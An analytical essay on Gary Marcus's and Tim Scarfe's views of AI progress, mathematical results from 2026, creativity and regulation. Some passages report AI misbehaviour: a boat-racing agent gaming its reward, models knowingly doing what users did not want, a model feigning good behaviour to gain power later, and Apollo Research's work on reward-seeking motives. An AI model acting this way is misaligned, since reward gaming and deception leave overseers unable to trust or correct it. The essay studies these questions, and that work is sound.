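AI progress was at first slower than the scenario forecast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on its numerical predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. The latest change followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. It is too early to judge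 the 2028 forecast, but it looks less extravagant than it did in 2025.

Marcus's worst prediction was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress that followed, and Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Few people did much better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd counts one of those problems as solved in September 2026.

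OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 covered 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of them and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many candidates. Most were general proofs, which have to cover every case. The usual form of contamination, in which a model has memorized solutions from its training data, cannot explain these results because no solutions were known.

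Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, responded the next day that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers, "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not described the architecture or the training, or said whether Lean checked finished proofs or helped to find them. He also said that nothing was known about the failure rate. Leech and colleagues partly answer this, since the 372 problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed. The full solution rate was roughly 6%, which is low, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

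Marcus's question about generality is a good one. A month earlier, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) had expected OpenAI's newest model to do best in fields where a computer can check the answers, and to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Progress in programming largely fits the first expectation. Todd reports that most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and that models reached that level in April. But results in programming are uneven. In ProgramBench, models must rebuild a program from its tests, and in June 2026 Machine Learning Street Talk put the success rate at roughly zero.

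AI research is harder to check than mathematics or programming, because it includes choosing what to try and judging what the results mean. METR's guess that AI causes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up is therefore some evidence against Marcus. But the estimate is rough, and even if AI helps people work faster, it may not be able to do the work reliably alone.

His economic prediction has done badly so far. In the keynote he said that inflated valuations and a lack of profit could lead to an AI winter. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, ahead of the $90 billion that expert forecasters had predicted for the end of the year. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, published in October, Marcus (2026) still doubted that the companies merited their valuations, citing price wars and potential liability for badly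 controlled agents. He may be right about the valuations, but revenue above forecasts does not suggest an AI winter.

Marcus also has a bet that will not be settled until after the end of 2027. He made it at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them. He offered odds of ten to one, so he will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, which Marcus first proposed as a test in 2014, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.

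In September 2026 Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. At least one task, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, now looks much closer. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, though the bet requires success on twenty papers out of twenty. The bet is still hard for Brundage to win, because even if AI does all the other tasks, he needs it to produce at least one of a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery.

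### Scarfe's account of understanding

Scarfe's doubts about LLMs overlap with Marcus's but draw heavily on the ideas of Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who launched the website Picbreeder in 2007. Visitors looked at images generated by small neural networks, chose one they liked, and got a new set of variations on it. They could publish the result for others to develop. One series of variations led to a picture of a skull, which nobody had set out to make.

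The skull network was very orderly inside. Changing one of its values opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. Stanley's group then trained the same kind of network directly to reproduce the picture. The new network's picture looked almost identical, but its internal structure was what the researchers call "fractured and entangled". Roughly, this means that information about one feature was scattered through the network, and values that affected one feature also affected unrelated ones. Stanley attributes the difference to the skull's history. At some point a visitor had kept a symmetrical ancestor of the skull, and all its descendants had symmetry built in.

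This is what Scarfe means by saying that LLMs have performance without competence. Budd and Scarfe argue that understanding an idea includes understanding how it developed, which they call its phylogeny, and that ordinary training ignores this. They concede that the Picbreeder comparison wasn't quite fair, since a network that has to produce only one image has no reason to learn anything general. Extending the result to LLMs, which must handle an enormous range of text, is therefore a hypothesis.

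They rank creativity on a scale from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. They place LLMs at the lowest level, combining existing ideas. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, is at the next level, exploring what the rules of a field allow. They credit no current system with the highest level, changing the rules.

Budd and Scarfe argue that constraints make creativity possible. They point out that an LLM may produce a fake citation and then, when asked to check it, correctly identify it as fake. Checking is a narrower task, which supplies some of the structure the model lacks. An expert user also supplies structure by writing precise instructions and rejecting bad output, and may then credit the model with the result. Budd and Scarfe call this the "supervisor illusion".

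They conclude that a creator need not intend the result, since many discoveries begin as accidents. Their view of agency is therefore more complex than a demand that AI have its own goals. Following Stanley, they argue that a fixed objective can hide the strange intermediate steps that lead to something new, and that people discover more when many of them follow their own interests independently.

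Marcus and Scarfe both doubt that matching patterns amounts to understanding, but they disagree about what is missing. Marcus thinks the systems lack certain components, above all operations over variables and a model of the world. Scarfe thinks it matters how a system acquired its knowledge. He and Budd note that a calculator follows explicit steps perfectly without being intelligent, so on their view adding symbols could not be enough.

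Marcus cites AlphaGo as a success for hybrid systems, whereas Budd and Scarfe admire its originality but stress how narrow such systems are. Researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a stronger program than AlphaGo, in 97% of games by causing it to blunder, although the opponent did not play Go well.

### Whether the 2026 results count against Scarfe

In January 2026, Budd and Scarfe quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that reasoning models had "told us nothing profound we didn't know already". Their example was a theorem that GPT-5 Pro had improved using standard tricks from the paper it was given. The remark was reasonable then, but the October release has made it out of date.

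Some of the new proofs start from existing ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used several times, which replaces a geometric object with one from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers that had relied on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Even if the model merely combined ideas it had read, as Budd and Scarfe could say, it applied a known method where nobody had thought to use it. That is a good example of working ingeniously within a field, which they call the "workhorse" of human creativity, and it is more than their ranking of LLMs allows.

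The supervisor illusion is not a convincing explanation either. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the model received most of its problems in a single prompt, which leaves little room for an expert to steer it. But people chose the problems, and Budd and Scarfe consider finding interesting questions a large part of creativity.

Their distinction between an LLM alone and an LLM joined to an outside checker is a better defence. They already credited the second kind of system with real discoveries, such as a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices in 48 steps, one fewer than the previous method. The proofs fit that exception if Lean guided OpenAI's model during its search, but not if Lean only checked the finished work.

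Results on ARC-AGI-3 raise another difficulty for Scarfe's argument. This version of Chollet's test puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. Machine Learning Street Talk wrote that the benchmark "stays easy for humans and breaks LLMs" in its notes for the July 2026 episode in which Scarfe made his case about performance and competence. Two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 99% with additional software around it, and did better than people on 96% of the levels. It kept compact symbolic notes on how each game worked, which Marcus called "extraordinarily" vindicating, though he said the key question was how robust the ability is. Scarfe can treat the additional software as another outside constraint, but that doesn't explain the 63% the model scored without it.

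Marcus could defend his account against this evidence by holding that performance never shows competence, but then no result could count against it. His account does make testable claims. Researchers could look inside a model trained in the ordinary way and see whether separate ideas have separate, reusable representations. They could also change one condition in a problem the model has solved and see whether it adapts the proof or repeats the old one. Budd and Scarfe say that Carlsen could adapt at once to chess with one rule changed, while AlphaZero would need retraining.

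Another test needs no access to the model. Budd and Scarfe suggest judging a discovery by how much new work it makes possible, which may become clear only years later. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do new things. If they do, the proofs will count as creative by Budd and Scarfe's measure, even if the network that wrote them turns out to be tangled internally.

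## AI risk and regulation

Marcus doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI, but he wants strict rules for the companies that build them, mostly for reasons unrelated to AGI. He argues that unreliable systems do harm when millions of people use them, that a few companies hold too much power over the technology, and that governments need institutions in place before someone invents a more dangerous kind of AI. In *We Have to Get It Right*, a podcast episode about *Taming Silicon Valley*, Harris and Raskin report his view that society is "woefully unprepared" for AI's risks no matter how quickly the technology advances.

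### From unreliable chatbots to regulation

Marcus told Hendrix that he grew up loving gadgets and thought well of the technology industry until ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022. He uses Microsoft to illustrate what changed. In 2016 the company withdrew its chatbot Tay within 12 hours, after it started repeating Nazi slogans. When its later chatbot Sydney told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and asked him to get a divorce, Microsoft patched the product and kept it running. Marcus attributes the difference to money. He compares AI companies to factories that dump chemicals in the water and leave society to deal with them.

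Some of the harms Marcus lists come from bad output, as when a chatbot makes a false and damaging statement about a real person, or a hiring program steers a ballet dancer away from a programming job because few dancers became programmers in the past. Others happen when the software does exactly what its user wants, as with fake nude pictures of teenage girls or a cloned voice in a kidnapping hoax. Marcus tends to blame both kinds on poor technology, saying that generative AI is "so bad at factuality" that people misuse it for misinformation and phishing. This doesn't explain fraud well, because a swindler needs a model that follows instructions and writes convincingly, and better models are more useful for that. LLMs have improved since 2024, which weakens Marcus's argument about errors but strengthens his argument about misuse.

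Marcus gave examples of harm but did not estimate how much there is. He said that discrimination by AI systems used in hiring was "almost certain", given what researchers know about them, but that no law let outsiders check. That is a good reason to require audits, but not yet a reason to ban anything. His argument was weaker when he asked how many people really need chatbots. OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales suggest that many customers find the products worth paying for, although revenue is not the same as benefit.

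The revenue also changes his argument about power. In 2024 he complained that an oversold technology was giving money and influence to a few people, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose company had never made a profit. It is now much harder to argue that this influence will disappear once investors notice the technology is oversold, and the worry about concentrated power no longer depends on the products being bad. Some of Marcus's evidence for that worry was thin. He guessed that OpenAI would become a surveillance company, partly because it had appointed Paul Nakasone, formerly of the National Security Agency, to its board. The Sydney episode is better evidence, because Microsoft alone decided whether a misbehaving product stayed on the market.

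Marcus made his argument about later technology before the book came out. *Will AI Destroy Us?*, published by Aaronson, is the transcript of a 2023 roundtable at which Marcus said that machines would eventually become smarter than people, perhaps in ten years or a thousand. He called the present a "dress rehearsal" and wanted governments to start drafting treaties at once. He feared that by the time the danger arrived, too many people would be pursuing commercial interests for anyone to act.

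Nobody knows what later AI technology will look like, but Marcus expects it to differ from today's LLMs, so detailed rules written for LLMs may not fit it. An expert agency that can revise its own rules would adapt better than a statute, which is close to the reason Marcus gives for wanting one.

### Present harms, catastrophe and extinction

Marcus considers extinction much less likely than catastrophe. At the roundtable he said it would be "pretty hard to actually terminate the entire human species", since people in Antarctica would be out of harm's way and people respond differently to any given pathogen. This is a reasonable point about a single plague or accident, but it doesn't address the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, had just made. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI pursuing its own ends might build so many power plants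 that the Earth's surface became too hot for people, which would make Antarctica unsafe too.

Marcus has a better reply to an earlier step in Yudkowsky's argument. He called it a presumption that machines would by default want something that leads to our demise and be effective enough to achieve it. He said AI systems so far had no real wants beyond what people programmed into them.

In Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (May 2025), the two men debated whether "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, is about 50% or less than 1%, according to the episode notes. It is unclear from the notes who defended which figure. The lower one fits what Marcus said in 2023, and Shapira belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, but the wording may be Shapira's. Even a low figure would not make precautions pointless, since few people would board an aeroplane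 with a 1 in 200 chance of crashing.

Catastrophe worried Marcus more, partly because of the flaws he saw in LLMs. He described the alignment problem as programming a system to do X and getting X′, something similar but not the same. The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, a transcript of Scarfe's 2026 interview with Beth Barnes and David Rein of METR, includes a simple example. Developers of a boat-racing agent placed coins along the course to encourage it, and the agent learned to spin in circles collecting coins instead of finishing the race. This is harmless in a game, but Marcus argued that the danger depends on how much power people give a system as well as on how clever it is. AutoGPT, an early program for running GPT-4 as an agent, could already access the internet and files and write code, which he found "pretty disconcerting".

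Marcus blamed such failures partly on systems not understanding what people intend. But in 2026 Rein told Scarfe that models are now "smart enough to understand that what they're doing isn't actually what you wanted", and do it anyway. When asked in conversation whether the same behaviour would be acceptable, they correctly answer no. If Rein is right, better understanding will not by itself make AI safe, even if Marcus's preferred designs provide it.

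By 2024 Marcus was also accusing AI companies of using doomsday talk to distract people from present harms. He told Hendrix that the "worst culprit" might be Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for warning that AGI might soon kill everyone while doing nothing to slow the race towards it. This is a guess about motives, and Marcus admitted that he did not know what Amodei believed. He did not object to other people studying the long-term dangers. The year before, he had joined a roundtable whose participants, according to Aaronson, all accepted that discussing catastrophe was not merely a "distraction".

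### Disclosure, audits and an agency

In his TED talk *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) called for a global non-profit organisation to regulate AI. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary, his AGI-24 keynote gave a fuller list of proposals.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data | Writers and artists cannot tell whether a company used their work | Which works influenced a particular output |
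| Disclosure of testing | The public cannot see what a company knows about its product | Whether the company ran the right tests |
| Independent audits | Outsiders cannot check systems for faults such as discrimination | What standard the auditors should apply |
| A national AI agency | Legislators are too slow to make rules for each new model | How to keep the agency independent |
| A global AI agency | One country's rules do not bind developers elsewhere | Why rival governments would obey it |

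Marcus and the artist Reid Southen showed that an image generator asked for a picture of an Italian plumber could produce Nintendo's Mario, even though the user had not asked for him. Image generators break their training material into statistical fragments, so they cannot trace a picture to its sources. A list of the training data would at least let artists ask for payment.

*Taming Silicon Valley* goes further, with suggestions that include data rights, layers of oversight and tax reform. Skeptic counts eight suggestions, while Marcus told Hendrix he thought there were about 11. Marcus also wants companies to test the risks and benefits of their systems before releasing them widely.

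Marcus would base the agency on the Food and Drug Administration. Senators do not study the trial data when a drug such as Wegovy comes out, he said, and they should not have to work out how GPT-6 differs from GPT-5. The comparison is good on expertise and speed but weaker on testing. A drug company tests a medicine against a named condition, whereas people use an LLM for thousands of purposes and connect it to other software. Barnes told Scarfe that almost all the uncertainty in METR's measurements comes from how models generalise to the real world. An agency that tested models only before release would miss much of what happens afterwards.

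Existing regulators might oversee AI instead of a new agency. Marcus praised the Federal Trade Commission's work on fraud under Lina Khan, but called the overall reliance on existing regulators "muddling through". Defamation law, for example, usually considers the speaker's intent, which a machine lacks. He conceded that a new agency would intrude on the responsibilities of many existing ones, and he did not expect Congress to create it soon.

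A more serious objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Large AI companies can afford lawyers and lengthy tests, and an agency short of experts would probably hire people from those companies. Small competitors might then face rules that their biggest rivals helped write. Marcus's other proposals partly answer this objection, because published test results and independent audits would let outsiders check the agency's work. The audits would help less if the auditors depended on the companies for fees or access.

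Critics also argue that regulation slows innovation, but Marcus replies that the market is already doing so. He told Hendrix that investors have put so much money into scaling that AI has become an "intellectual monoculture" in which other ideas cannot compete. He wants the government to fund research into more controllable kinds of AI and offer tax incentives for socially useful ones. Neither measure need slow innovation, but compulsory testing could, because a fixed cost weighs most on small companies, including those trying the alternatives he favours. He also suggested that the public stop using generative AI until it improved, as people would refuse to fly in unsafe aeroplanes, but doubted that enough people would join in.

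US policy in late 2026 resembles Marcus's proposals in one respect, since the federal government sees some models before the public does. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October article in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". But Marcus wanted disclosure to the public, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

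Machine Learning Street Talk's notes for a July interview say that Cosine, a British company, set out to build a national model because of the ban on exporting Anthropic's Fable. If national restrictions lead other countries to build their own systems, they strengthen the case for a global agency but make one harder to create.

### A pause and three red lines

In the June 2025 discussion, Marcus, Kokotajlo and Hendrycks considered stronger measures than audits. They spent about three minutes on whether to stop or delay AI and five on defining the red lines, according to the chapter times in *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*. Their positions in this report come from the machine-written summary, which is error-prone.

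Kokotajlo thought stopping AI development was reasonable if the present course led to a terrible outcome. He favoured developing AI slowly, with rival developers able to inspect each other and a continuing debate about safety before each advance. Hendrycks was sceptical of stopping now and wanted countries to coordinate on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost everything. Marcus had become more pessimistic about politics. He thought technology companies were so greedy that they were unlikely to share the wealth through a universal basic income, and that the case for stopping grew stronger if nobody could see a political solution.

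One proposed red line would ban fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without people and each generation speeds up the next. Another would ban companies from deploying agents with expert-level virology or offensive hacking skills without robust safeguards. The third would require developers to secure the weights of models above a certain level of capability against theft.

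It is unclear from the summary who proposed the red lines, though Hendrycks is the most likely candidate. He argued that the limit on self-improvement mattered most, and in a conversation with Lawfare he named expert-level virology and cyber capabilities as things to watch for.

One speaker distinguished between aligning a model and aligning the process that produces later models. The case for prioritizing self-improvement rests on this distinction. Engineers might test one model thoroughly and find it safe, but if that model designs another, which designs a third within days, small departures from what people wanted could accumulate before anyone has tested the result.

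The limit would be hard to define, however. A company could keep one person to approve each step and say its research was not "fully" automated. METR already credits AI with most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, so full automation may arrive gradually, with no obvious moment when a company crosses the limit.

The participants disagree more about enforcement than about the list itself. Hendrycks accepted that upholding the ban might take deterrence and even skirmishes between countries before they agreed on treaties. Marcus had said in 2023 that the world was nowhere near the point of bombing data centres, which Yudkowsky was prepared to do if a country broke a worldwide ban. Aaronson worried then about causing a catastrophe while trying to prevent one. Someone who shares Marcus's doubts about LLMs could still support a ban on self-improvement, since forbidding something that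 is not about to happen gives up little. But threatening force to uphold the ban would be dangerous even if he were right about the technology.

Commercial pressure is the main reason to doubt that companies would respect such limits voluntarily. A speaker in *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* complained that companies were leaving out techniques that make models harder to attack because using them lowered scores by "a percent or two" on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. The speaker is not identified, but the remark describes the kind of trade-off that Marcus thinks companies make badly without regulation.

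Governments have sometimes restrained a technology. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, Brad Carson, the former congressman Duggar interviewed, cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on limits to genetic engineering. He also pointed out that the West still controls the chips AI runs on. Asilomar is an encouraging precedent, but it was an easier case because genetic engineering was then a small academic field without a large industry depending on it. Chips are more practical to monitor.

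Kokotajlo has since developed his position into a plan for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, which 80,000 Hours covers in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Reason reported in November 2026 that US Representative Greg Casar had made a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

### Scarfe on existential risk

Scarfe's fullest known statement on extinction is his 2023 commentary with David Foster on the Munk Debate. The show notes attribute most of its conclusions to both men. In the debate, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI has an unparalleled "blast radius". According to Machine Learning Street Talk, Scarfe and Foster strongly disagreed with him because he offered no credible mechanism by which AI would kill everyone. They also rejected Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that machines would necessarily develop a desire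 for self-preservation, as they found no evidence of such desires in existing systems.

They agreed with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that stories of malevolent or misguided superintelligence were speculation. Yann LeCun also denied that AI was an existential threat, but Scarfe complained that without details about the limits of current systems, the discussion had turned into "philosophy". He and Foster thought that many components of human-level AI were still missing, including a body, emotions and common sense.

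Asking for a mechanism is fair, since a warning that doesn't explain how the harm would happen is hard to assess or act on. The demand for evidence from existing systems is less convincing, because the warnings were about machines that nobody had built, and a harmless chatbot in 2023 is weak evidence that those would be safe. Scarfe and Foster also held that restrictions on research would need extraordinary evidence, but how much is needed depends on the restriction. Halting AI research would require a very strong case, but making companies publish their safety tests would not.

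Scarfe's September 2024 interview with Marcus had chapters on existential risk and regulation, but their titles don't show whether Scarfe repeated these objections. His own words are available from the METR interview, published on 4 May 2026 as Machine Learning Street Talk's *The AI Models Smart Enough to Know They're Cheating*. It has sections on scheming and recursive self-improvement, but Scarfe's early questions were mainly about whether tests measure real ability. According to the Transcript Desk, he raised data contamination, answers adapted from similar examples, and shortcuts, which he described as "doing the right thing for the wrong reasons". He said that even a correct answer left a "lingering risk" that the system was not really doing the task.

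Barnes raised a more worrying version of the problem. A model with its own goal may act "nice" because it expects to gain power later, and so behave exactly like a model that reliably does what people want. Tests of behaviour could not tell the two apart.

Scarfe took up this question on 31 July in an interview with three researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden goals. Machine Learning Street Talk introduced the interview by asking whether an AI can "do the right thing for the wrong reason". Scarfe had used almost the same phrase about benchmarks in May. In the interview, the wrong reason is a motive, such as seeking the grader's approval. The researchers discussed a method, developed with OpenAI, for measuring whether a model behaves well mainly because it believes good behaviour earns a reward. Their results for OpenAI's o3 came from an intermediate version without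 safety training, so they do not show how the released model behaved.

Apollo partnered with MLST on the episode, although MLST kept editorial control, and the guests helped choose the subject. The interview is therefore weak evidence that Scarfe has changed his mind about extinction. In it, however, he does examine the sort of evidence that he and Foster said was missing in 2023, when they objected that nobody had shown AI systems developing dangerous desires.
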